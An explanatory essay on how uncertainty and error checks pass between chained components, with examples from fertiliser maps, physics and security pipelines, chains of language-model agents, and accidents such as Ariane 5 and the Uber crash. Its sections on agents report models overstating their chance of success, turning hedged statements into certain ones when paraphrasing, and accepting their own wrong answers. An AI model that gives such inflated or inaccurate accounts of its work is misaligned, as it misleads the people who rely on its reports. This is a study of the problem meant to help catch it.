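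Samples can carry information that an average and a typical error leave out. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the square contains 7.8 parts per million and a 20% chance that it lies on an old manure heap and contains 13.8. The average is still 9 and the typical error is still 2.4, but the right rate is either 157 or 109 pounds, and the 147 pounds based on the average is wrong in both cases. The samples would form two clusters, which would be a reason to check for the manure heap. If each sample is a map of the whole field, the samples also preserve errors that all the squares share, such as a laboratory bias.

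Running a formula 1,000 times takes almost no compute, but running a language-model agent 1,000 times could take a lot. Samples also omit any source of error missing from the model that drew them, so if that model leaves out laboratory bias, all 1,000 maps will too.

The raw evidence may reveal something nobody thought to quantify, such as a note that the crew took the cores before a week of rain. But a receiver needs expertise and time to use that evidence, and partly repeats the upstream component's work. The receiver can also fail to act on what it reads, as Gong and colleagues' receivers did.

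### Tests in particle physics

Physicists have tested how much a model improves when it also receives the uncertainty of its input. When a neutrino hits an atom in a tank of liquid argon, it can produce showers of particles that leave broken trails, and a chain of neural networks reconstructs the event from the fragments. *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions* (Douglas, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) studies a network in the middle of this chain. The network groups the fragments into showers and identifies which fragment started each one.

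One paper added random errors to simulated inputs, with a typical size of 10 to 30% of each value. It then trained 50 networks that received the typical size of each error and 50 that received a constant instead. Knowing the error sizes raised accuracy from 84.6% to 86.4% at matching fragments and from 92.3% to 92.8% at finding the starting fragment. The first gain removes only about 12% of the mistakes, though the paper calls that task greatly improved. The second task may have gained less because a starting fragment often has a cone shape that points towards the others, and this clue remains useful when the measurements are noisy.

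Calibration did not improve in either task, although the networks became more confident. The test also favoured passing uncertainty on, because the researchers created the errors and could give the networks the errors' exact typical size. In a real chain, an upstream model would have to estimate that size.

In *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline*, Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025) tried to follow uncertainty through a chain that reconstructs particle tracks for experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. One network scores possible links between points where particles hit the detector and drops the least likely ones. A second network scores the remaining links, and a fixed algorithm joins them into tracks.

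They wanted a formula that would give the second network's uncertainty from the first's, but found none they could solve for realistic networks. Instead, they ran the first network 100 times with random parts switched off and sent each result through the same second network. Each run could drop different links. If a link remained in only 47 runs, they calculated its uncertainty from those 47, which leaves out the chance that the link disappears.

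About half of the second network's uncertainty came from the first. This figure is rough, partly because the paper adds distributions of standard deviations, which do not add the way variances do. The paper's theoretical section also swaps two labels. By the law of total variance, the inherited part is the variance of the second network's average output as its input changes, but the paper calls this part intrinsic. The experiment measured the inherited part correctly, by varying the first network while keeping the second fixed.

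The share of particles whose tracks the chain found varied by only about 0.05% between runs. That share is an average over a whole dataset, so errors on individual tracks can cancel. A physicist measuring the overall share could ignore the inherited uncertainty, but one studying a single unusual track might need to account for it.

The second network's scores were also badly calibrated. The best cut-off for removing false links was 0.01, whereas calibrated scores would have put it near 0.5. Correcting the scores only raised the share of particles the chain found from 94.4% to 94.5%, because Péron and colleagues had chosen suitable cut-offs for each version. A receiver can therefore use a miscalibrated score if someone tunes it to that score, but the tuning may fail when the upstream model changes.

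### A security pipeline with one headline number

Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024), in *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, modelled what happens when a chain leaves its upstream errors out of the final figure. In their pipeline, a detector looks for vulnerable pieces of code, a second tool tries to fix them, and the detector then checks the results. If the fixer never breaks good code, the share of vulnerabilities that the pipeline repairs is:

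pipeline's repair rate = detector's recall × fixer's success rate

A tool called AIBugHunter has a reported recall of 0.86, the share of vulnerable pieces of code that its detector finds, and a reported fixer success rate of 0.44. Out of 879 vulnerable pieces, the detector would find 756 and the fixer would repair 333 of those, so the pipeline's overall repair rate would be 0.38.

Mezzi and colleagues then collected 2,328 recall values from 115 publications on such detectors. The values ranged from 0.07 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.74. When they used this range of recall values in their simulation, the repair rate ranged from 0.03 to 0.47. They compare these repair rates with 0.44, the rate for the fixer alone, but 0.38 is the fairer comparison. Their formula doesn't allow a rate above 0.44, so the extra 0.03 is probably random variation in the simulation.

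The bottom of the range applies if AIBugHunter's detector is as bad as the worst one in the literature. A company that had tested the detector on its own code could use a much narrower range. With the mean recall, the repair rate would be 0.33.

The final check can also hide failures. The fixer leaves 423 of the pieces it receives vulnerable, and a checker with a recall of 0.86 would pass about 59 of them. The pipeline would then report 392 successful repairs, 15% of them false. The detector also missed 123 vulnerable pieces at the start, so about 182 vulnerable pieces in total would be labeled clean.

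### How a signal changes its meaning

In chains of language models, a measure of uncertainty often changes form between components. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this happens. A system may pass the measure from step to step, or merge measures from several branches by weighting the answers by their confidence or keeping only the most reliable one. It can also store the measure for later runs, for example to decide which examples to train on.

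One of their examples is an assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can get an exception to buy a laptop, but the passages the assistant retrieves mostly cover employees. The retrieval software records the poor coverage and can search again. The language model provides a separate measure of confidence in its draft answer. If support remains weak, the system turns doubt about the draft into a statement about missing information, warning the employee that the policy on contractors appears incomplete.

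A component can misuse a confidence score even when the score is accurate. Xia and colleagues describe components that apply a score to the wrong thing, such as treating confidence in a retrieved passage as confidence in the final answer. A component may also use a score for a decision that the score can't support. A score that ranks drafts well enough to choose which ones to review first may be too unreliable to justify sending out every draft that scores above 90%. Xia and colleagues recommend that a signal include a description of what it refers to and which decisions it can support.

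More detailed signals of uncertainty are harder to pass on because the next component must be able to store and use them. If a signal is lost between two components, someone who later reviews only the result cannot recover it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, attribute much of the loss of uncertainty information to the form of the messages. An agent that favors one search tool over another by only 51 to 49 can issue exactly the same command as an agent that is certain. Because the command is complete and valid, the next agent may trust it too much. In their tests, every model was less overconfident when it also received an uncertainty signal.

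Some researchers argue that a single uncertainty score is not enough because it does not show why the upstream model was unsure. An ambiguous request calls for asking the user a question, while weak evidence calls for another search. They propose passing on part of the upstream model's internal state, such as the numbers inside its network that represent competing options. But the receiving model must be able to use those numbers, and a person cannot easily inspect them. A sentence explaining the doubt would be easier to pass on and check, though it may not be accurate.

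### Stated confidence compared with results

A signal is of limited use if it was wrong to begin with. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
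|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Software can correct this kind of bias by scaling down the estimates to match past results, which nearly eliminated GPT's calibration error. But an agent that gave every solution a 35% chance would also be perfectly calibrated on average, and its estimates would be useless for deciding which solutions to check. Given one working solution and one failed one, the reviewers rated the working one higher only 51 to 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

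Asking the reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates and improved calibration. For Claude, it also raised the share of correct comparisons from 55% to 64%, but with only 100 tasks, this could be chance. Claude's confidence fell as it worked in 97% of tasks, by similar amounts whether it was succeeding or failing, so the drop did little to distinguish failures from successes.

These models are about a year old, but other tests have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that no tested model fully overcame its overconfidence and that reasoning models were no better at predicting their own success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave estimates above the actual success rate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language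 Models* (2026) found overconfidence on hard tests but underconfidence on easy ones. A correction fitted to hard tasks could therefore worsen the estimates for easy ones.

Training can make an agent's confidence estimates more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to output its confidence at every step of a task, rewarding it when the confidence matched the final outcome. In a simulated household, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. After training, the agent's confidence at the first step indicated which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less reliable for distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task.

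In a related test on recorded runs, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as average. But in two of the three test environments, the step number and the length of the output predicted success better than the trained confidence score did. Anyone testing a confidence score should compare it with simple predictors like these.

### Doubt in a summary

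Agents often pass on doubt in words such as "may" and "suggests", and another agent may then rewrite the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. In one case, the report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, but the model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

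Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as less certain. With radiology sentences, the effect built up over repeated paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Certainty in the scientific sentences mostly changed in the first paraphrase and then stayed about the same.

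When told to preserve certainty, the models raised it about as often as they lowered it, but they still changed it in about 40% of the rewrites. There would no longer be a consistent bias across many summaries, but a reader could not rely on the wording of any one of them. Larger models did not consistently do better.

A language model judged these differences, which people often disagree about. The model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, so the overall pattern is more reliable than its judgment of any one sentence. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found a similar loss in summaries of Japanese videos, which mainly dropped the speakers' conversational hedges. Recording uncertainty as a number in a separate field, which the next agent copies instead of rewriting, avoids this problem.

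### Two inputs with one source

Suppose a second map also puts the square's nitrate at 9. If the two readings have independent errors of 2.4, the typical error of their average is 1.7. But if the second map was made from the same laboratory sheet as the first, the error is still 2.4. A receiver that treats the maps as independent counts the same evidence twice and underestimates the error.

A unanimous vote is weaker evidence when the agents' errors share a source. Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 34.3% of the time and all three wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer will be right about 93% of the time. If all three rely on the same document and read it the same way, they will always agree, and their unanimous answer will be right only 70% of the time.

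Models can also share errors without sharing a document. Before Kaddour and colleagues' agents started work, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed for 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. When they looked for bugs in finished solutions, they agreed on only 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. They probably agreed so often at first because all three were overconfident.

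To avoid double counting, a component can label each piece of information with an identifier for its original source, such as the laboratory sheet number, and later components can keep that label. This also helps when a claim returns to the agent that made it. If one agent guesses that a supplier has closed, a second agent writes the guess into a report, and the first later reads that report, the first can tell from the identifier that the apparent confirmation is its own guess. Identifiers cannot reveal that two models learned the same mistake in training. If nobody knows how much the errors in two equally reliable nitrate readings overlap, the safe choice when combining them is to keep the typical error at 2.4.

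### Acting on doubt

The simplest response to uncertainty is to hedge. Suppose the best estimate of the nitrogen rate is 173 pounds, with a typical error of 8, and each missing pound costs three times as much as each extra one. The cheapest rate on average is the one with a 75% chance of being enough, which is about 178 pounds. If missing and extra pounds cost the same, the cheapest rate is 173.

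A receiver can also gather more data or fall back on a default, such as the field average. With the Idaho variances, these are the typical errors that nitrate alone would cause in the square's rate:

| Nitrate estimate for the square | Typical error in the rate (lb/acre) |
|---|---|
| The single reading at face value | 19 |
| The field average | 9 |
| The field average, adjusted for one reading | 8 |
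| The field average, adjusted for two readings | 7 |

Using the default is much better than taking the reading at face value, and a second sample would improve the rate by less than a pound. The samples would be worth more in a larger field with more real variation. In general, another measurement is worth taking only if it could change the action and is expected to save more than it costs.

An agent may gather more data by searching again or asking the user a question. Xia and colleagues also describe systems that pass a task to a stronger model when a cheaper model's output is uncertain. In either case, the software that decides whether to take the extra step must receive the uncertainty estimate before the agent acts.

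When several models recommend changes to a default, a receiver can limit the change if they disagree. Suppose the default is 179 pounds and three models recommend 144, 149 and 184. Their average is 159, a cut of 20 pounds. A rule might allow changes of up to 30 pounds when the models are within 10 pounds of each other, but only 10 pounds when they differ by more than 30. These models differ by 40 pounds, so the grower would apply 169. This cap limits the damage from one bad model, but it gives no protection when all the models make the same mistake. In Wang and Yang's wheat tests, a limit based on disagreement made almost no difference.

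The last option is to stop or hand the decision to a person. Suppose a correct automatic refund saves a company $20 in staff time and a wrong one loses $180. The agent should act only if its chance of being right exceeds 180 ÷ (180 + 20), or 90%. If the agent's stated confidence is 95% but it is right only 75% of the time, it will follow this rule and issue refunds that lose the company an average of $30 each.

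*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing an uncertainty method based on the requirements of the task. In its example, a factory inspects products by camera and sends uncertain cases to a person, with a target of fewer than one defective product in 10,000 leaving the plant. The developers can then test whether a method meets that target. However, the inspectors may be unable to keep up with the uncertain cases, and a sprayer that stops whenever it is unsure leaves weeds alive.

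### Reasons to pass on less

Passing every uncertainty estimate to every component would waste effort. A spreader's controller needs an application rate and cannot use an error range for nitrate. Adding that range may not change even the nitrogen formula's output if the nitrate estimate is already the best available and applying too much nitrogen causes the same loss as applying too little.

Estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain. The estimate of 2.4 parts per million comes from only 12 points in Idaho. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval for that field's typical error runs from about 1.8 to 3.3, and a field in Nebraska could differ more. A precise range such as 5.05 to 12.95 would overstate how much anyone knows.

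The need to report uncertainty can also restrict the design of the whole chain. Sialelli, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products*, a guide to making maps from satellite data, that the uncertainty a map must report limits which models its makers can use. They write that the failures they see most often in published maps are mismatches between stages, so the makers need to agree on the final format before training a model.

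Even a good warning may have little effect on the receiver, as when Gong and colleagues labelled drafts as unverified. People do respond to warnings, but the warnings need to be accurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong messages when it gave no warning. When the researchers put warnings on every wrong message and no correct ones, people accepted 34% of the wrong messages and about as many correct ones as before.

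The system's own warnings were less accurate. Of these warnings, 69% appeared on messages that were actually wrong, and they did not significantly reduce acceptance of those errors. When a warning appeared on a correct message, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. People accepted errors without a warning slightly more often than before (62% compared with 56%). This difference could be due to chance, but people may reasonably take the absence of a warning as a sign that the message is safe.

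A reasonable compromise is for each component to pass on only what could change the next decision and to keep the rest where later components can find it. For the cornfield, the nitrogen formula should receive the reading, its typical error, the sampling date and the laboratory sheet number. The grower should receive the recommended rate, a rounded range and the main reason for doubt. The spreader should receive only the rate.

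## Where a check should sit and what it must see

If a nitrate reading arrives with its laboratory sheet number, someone can check it against the sheet before the formula uses it. Once only the fertiliser rate is left, nobody can work back to the reading, because many combinations of yield, nitrate and organic matter give the same rate. This suggests that evidence should be checked before a component turns it into something else.

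### Planted errors in financial reports

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested this in a chain of four agents. A Researcher copies figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into a short report, and a Reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar ran 140 questions through the chain and changed 346 figures in the Researcher's output, shifting sums of money and other large numbers by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

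One of their examples gives Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, and the Writer attributes the rise to supply chains. That rate implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the cost had fallen by 4%. A correction at the first handoff replaces one number, but a correction at the end also has to replace the growth rate and the explanation for a rise that never happened.

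They compared three versions of the chain:

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the right figure | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Each gate was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the true figures, allowing a 2% difference. When it found a wrong number, it added a note with the correction for the next agent. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, and all three together flagged 76.9%.

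The gates were better at removing errors than at repairing them. In about a third of the cases they caught (87 of 266), the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not insert the right one. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score. The score measured internal consistency, so a consistent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a figure missing. The score also seems to vary by chance, since it differed by 0.28 between the first two versions even though the end check could not change the report.

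### Whether timing matters more than method

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their main comparison cannot establish this, because the gates could pass corrections on while the end check could only detect errors. The drop from 60.7% to 58.4% must therefore be variation between runs. A fair test of timing would let the end check send the report back with the right figures.

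Another of their experiments separates timing from method better. They looked for the planted errors in all four agents' outputs, using GPT-4o without any sources and a matching program that had the true figures:

| Output checked | GPT-4o without sources | Program with true figures |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

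Checking the first output instead of the last raised detection by 21 to 25 percentage points, and using the program instead of GPT-4o raised it by 12 to 20. A late check with the true figures found nearly as many errors as an early one without them. Some of the drop in detection along the chain may be harmless, because in the version with no check, 39% of the errors had vanished from the final report and so could not be found there.

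The paper also makes late gates look worse than they were. It reports that 89.3% of errors escaped the third gate, but that is a share of all 346 errors, only 24.6% of which were still in the Writer's text. The third gate flagged 10.7% of the original errors, or roughly 43% of those it could have found. The same calculation gives about 74% for the second gate and 78% for the first. The first gate is still the best place to start, but nobody ran the chain with that gate alone, so it is unclear how much the others add.

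These chains used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models. Better models would probably flag more of the figures. When Singh and Pawar had several models look for errors in the Researcher's output without sources, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them and the much newer Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. But a cost that is 15% too high can be plausible, and then even an excellent model can't detect the error without the filing.

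### A nitrogen cap and an agronomist

The English wheat system that uses Gemini combines a simple rule, a cap on the season's total nitrogen, with an agronomist's review. Gemini must also stay within any limit the grower sets on a single dose. Wang and colleagues used the system on two commercial farms and in two field trials. Of the 18 events they logged, six came from weather delays, four from machinery, four from costs, three from protein targets, and one from Gemini's own use of feed-wheat logic, which the agronomist caught.

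The cap only prevents applying too much nitrogen over the season. If the plan is 220 kilograms per hectare, a proposal for 260 fails. One trial applied 220 in total and saved 44.6 of it for a late dose, which helps raise grain protein. Moving that dose to February would leave the total at 220, and deleting it would lower the total to about 175. The cap would allow both changes, although either could cost a milling-wheat grower the protein premium.

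A minimum total would not solve this, because a large cut can be legitimate. On the feed-wheat farm, the season's total fell by 18.2% after the grower asked for a recalculation based on the soil. A rule requiring a late dose for milling wheat might have caught Gemini's mistake, but only if someone had thought of the rule and the software had information about what the wheat was for.

The log records one model error in 18 events, a rate of 5.6% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 27%. The reviewer's detection rate is even less certain. The agronomist caught the only known error, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and any mistake the agronomist overlooked would not be in the log. At harvest, the two trials had used 12.5% and 24.1% less nitrogen than standard practice, with no significant difference in yield or protein. These results are encouraging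 for the system as a whole, but no plots received unreviewed proposals, so the trials cannot show how much the review contributed.

### Access to the original evidence

The agronomist knew the purpose of the crop, and the gates in the financial chain had access to the true figures. A gate with access only to the previous agent's account can enforce that agent's mistakes.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured the difference on 48 artificial business tasks. One agent reads a request with two mandatory requirements and writes a brief. Other agents, which never receive the request, propose settings and combine them into a decision. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, and no attempt to interfere, the results were:

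| Brief and check | Right decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Structured fields, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Program checks against the first agent's list | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Program checks against the true requirements | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

The zero in the last row follows from the design, because the program blocked any decision that broke a true requirement. The 14.6% is what remains when the list is wrong or incomplete. Checking against that list produced no more right decisions than structured fields alone. It mostly turned wrong decisions into refusals, which is an improvement only if a refusal does less harm than a mistake.

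With two other small models, the check against the agent's list did slightly worse than structured fields with no check. Wrong decisions rose from 2.8% to 11.1% with one model and from 8.3% to 16.7% with the other, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. The check may have done worse because a false requirement on the list can cause the system to "repair" a correct decision.

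### Independence from the component

The share of errors that get past a check is:

errors that pass = component's error rate × chance that the check misses those errors

If a component is wrong 10% of the time and the check misses 20% of its errors, 2% of outputs are wrong and still pass. If the component and the check tend to fail on the same cases, and the check misses 80% of the errors, 8% of outputs are wrong and still pass. A check's miss rate on a different component's errors is therefore a poor guide to how many of this component's errors it will miss. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a separate checker isn't automatically independent, and that developers have to measure both components' errors on the same cases.

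Singh and Pawar multiply the miss rates of their three gates and predict that 10.6% of errors will survive, but 23.1% got past all three, although some of those later dropped out of the text. Multiplying assumes that the gates miss errors independently. These gates were copies of one program, so a number in a format that the first copy couldn't match would probably get past the others too.

Models are similarly weak at checking themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answering questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even when the answers' source was hidden. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed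 pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

Repeating the work in a different form can also help catch errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has a model write the same software specification in two formal languages and compares the results. When both versions were wrong, they agreed on the same mistake 21.9% of the time on one set of problems, compared with 25.2% for two versions in a single language. On another set, the rates were 5.7% and 10.1%. The gain is modest, and agreement between the two versions was still far from proof that they were correct.

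Comparing a fertilizer spreader's log with the prescription map can miss errors in the amount applied. According to UGA Extension's *Avoid these common mistakes during fertilizer application with broadcast spreaders* (2023), spinner spreaders have no sensor for the rate that leaves the machine. The display calculates it mainly from settings the operator entered. If the operator enters the wrong product density, the machine can spread the wrong amount and still log the prescribed amount. Weighing what lands in a pan is a more independent check because it doesn't rely on those settings.

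A checker's independence needs retesting when models change. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weaker models make errors that are more obvious, such as contradicting themselves, and so easier for a checker to reject. A checker that worked well on an older model may miss a larger share of a newer model's errors, even if the newer model makes fewer.

### Power to stop or correct

In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a file of thruster data was in pound-seconds and the navigation software required newton-seconds. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), this caused the thrusters' effect to be underestimated by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft was meant to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, but later calculations put its actual altitude at 57 kilometres, below the 80 it needed to survive.

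For months, people had noticed signs of the error in mismatches between the expected and observed signals, but they reported them only informally. One method of calculating the path consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the others did. Nobody resolved the disagreement, and the team did not perform a fifth course correction. The evidence was good enough to justify an investigation, but no rule required the mission to wait for one.

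*VReAct* (2026) builds such a rule into agent software by putting the checker outside the agent's control, so the agent cannot continue after a rejection. The check also has to come before the action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on a whole plan, on each action before it happens, and on the record afterwards. Checking the record afterwards can improve the next run, but it cannot recall an email or remove herbicide from a crop.

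Stopping a bad output is useful only if something sensible happens next. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), a program checks a model's reasoning in about 25 milliseconds. It found a violation in 22 to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, but the model still had to work out what had gone wrong. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the right value directly in the next agent's input, instead of a note asking the agent to use it. If the right value isn't available, a gate needs a fallback, such as the field's average rate or a person who can decide in time.

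### When every component passes

Suppose five components run in sequence, and each can inflate the value by up to 5% and still pass its own check. If each inflates it by 5%, all five pass, but the final value is 28% too high (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). Components can also pass while relying on incompatible assumptions, or fail in a place none of the checks covers.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a computer network at MIT that checked data on every hop between gateways. One gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data inside its memory. The checks covered only the transfers between gateways, so they all passed while the fault corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to find the damage by comparing the files with old listings.

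Their remedy is to store a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original file. The receiving computer saves the file, reads it back from disk and recalculates the checksum. If the two checksums differ, it requests the file again. This end check works because it has evidence from the original and can trigger a retry. Singh and Pawar's end check had the evidence but could not trigger any action.

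Early checks still save work. If a network loses 1% of its packets and any loss means resending the whole file, a file of 100 packets needs about three attempts on average, and a file of 500 needs about 150. Resending each lost packet immediately avoids nearly all of these repeated attempts. Saltzer and colleagues therefore justify early checks as a performance improvement and rely on the final check for correctness.

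The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in June 1996 had passed many tests of its parts. Its guidance units used software from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight, a value exceeded what the software could convert to an integer, in a calculation that Ariane 5 didn't need after lift-off. The active unit shut down, and so did its backup, which ran identical software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had tested the unit under harsher conditions than they expected, but never with Ariane 5's flight path. In simulations of the complete flight, they used a software substitute for the unit.

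The software had detected the error but made things worse by shutting the unit down. That response makes sense if the fault is random and the backup is healthy, but here both units had the same design error. The board noted that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes testing the complete system with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible.

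On a farm, such a test would mean following a known soil sample through the laboratory, the map and the spreader, then weighing the fertiliser caught in pans and the grain at harvest. For agents, developers can plant errors in the source data, run the real chain on a copy of the company's systems and count how many of those errors lead to a wrong final action. They also need runs without planted errors to count false alarms. If 300 varied runs produce no harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. An end-to-end test doesn't locate the fault, so developers also need a record of what each step passed to the next.

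### What a handoff should state

A gate can compare a value with the evidence only if it knows what the value means. Five items would have exposed, or at least made it possible to catch, failures like these:

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Units | The Mars orbiter's navigators used thruster data that were 4.45 times too small |
| Date of measurement | A nitrate test from before a week of rain looks current |
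| Coordinates | A machine applies a rate in the wrong part of the field |
| Valid range | Ariane 5 used guidance software outside the limits of its design |
| Original source | Several agents repeat one document's error, and a vote treats them as independent |

Each data file has to include its unit, and the receiving program has to reject a file whose unit is missing or wrong. A written standard isn't enough. The Mars project had one that required metric units, and the navigators assumed that the file followed it.

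Farm software still leaves much of the checking to the user. An Ag Leader guide warns that its mapping program may default to thousands of seeds per acre when the user wants single seeds. A sprayer manual on ManualsLib tells the operator to choose the data column and units when loading a map, and warns that a wrong choice will make the sprayer misapply the product. A thousandfold error should be obvious, but a machine that reads 179 pounds per acre as 179 kilograms per hectare will apply about 160 pounds per acre, which looks reasonable.

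Errors in a map's coordinates can be just as hard to notice. The same manual describes a setting that applies a default rate whenever the sprayer leaves the mapped area. If the coordinates are wrong, the sprayer could treat the whole field as outside the map and spray all of it at that rate. A gate can prevent this by checking that the map overlaps the field boundary before the job starts.

A component's stated valid range should cover the conditions under which it works as well as the values it accepts. The Ariane board wanted such a statement to be mandatory for critical equipment. A yield model trained on rates up to 192 kilograms of nitrogen could state that limit, so that a gate would flag a recommendation of 250. The source of the evidence also matters when a system saves effort by checking only close votes among agents. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large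 Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) points out that agents can agree by a wide margin because of a single mistake in evidence they share, and such a system would let that mistake through.

### Deliberate changes

Accidental errors sometimes produce strange values, but someone who tampers with data can choose values that look normal. Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment*, simulated altered fertiliser rates on a 100-acre Nebraska cornfield. Profit fell by 12 to 29% in their three scenarios, but a check on only the total in-season fertiliser would have passed all three because that total changed by less than 0.4%.

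The estimated losses are probably too high. Freyhof and colleagues calculated yields by running the Nebraska formula backwards, so each missing pound of nitrogen lowers the calculated yield by more than a bushel of corn. In real fields, a small shortage near the best rate reduces yield much less. A check on totals is equally weak whatever the size of the loss, and it is just as weak against an accidental swap of two zones.

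A gate can catch such changes by comparing the rate for each place with the approved map. A digital signature helps by showing whether anyone has altered the file since its author signed it, but it doesn't show whether the file was right when signed or whether the machine followed it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, signatures exposed every change made to a list of requirements in transit, but a list that was already wrong when the software signed it passed as genuine.

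## Who is responsible when no component sees the whole decision

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier and tracked her until the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why the car didn't brake, describing a failure between the software that labelled objects and the software that predicted their movements.

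The first program labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". The second used the label and the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. These were Herzberg's labels:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
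| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

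When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 60 feet during the pause. By then, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

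The pause was probably not the main problem. By a rough calculation, braking without it would have lowered the impact speed only to between 31 and 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Keeping the earlier positions could have gained several seconds. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later made that change and others. In its simulation of the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. However, the same crash had prompted many of the changes.

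Uber's converted Volvo also had its original emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo ran 20 simulations with its own system switched on, varying Herzberg's movements and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

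### What the operator could see

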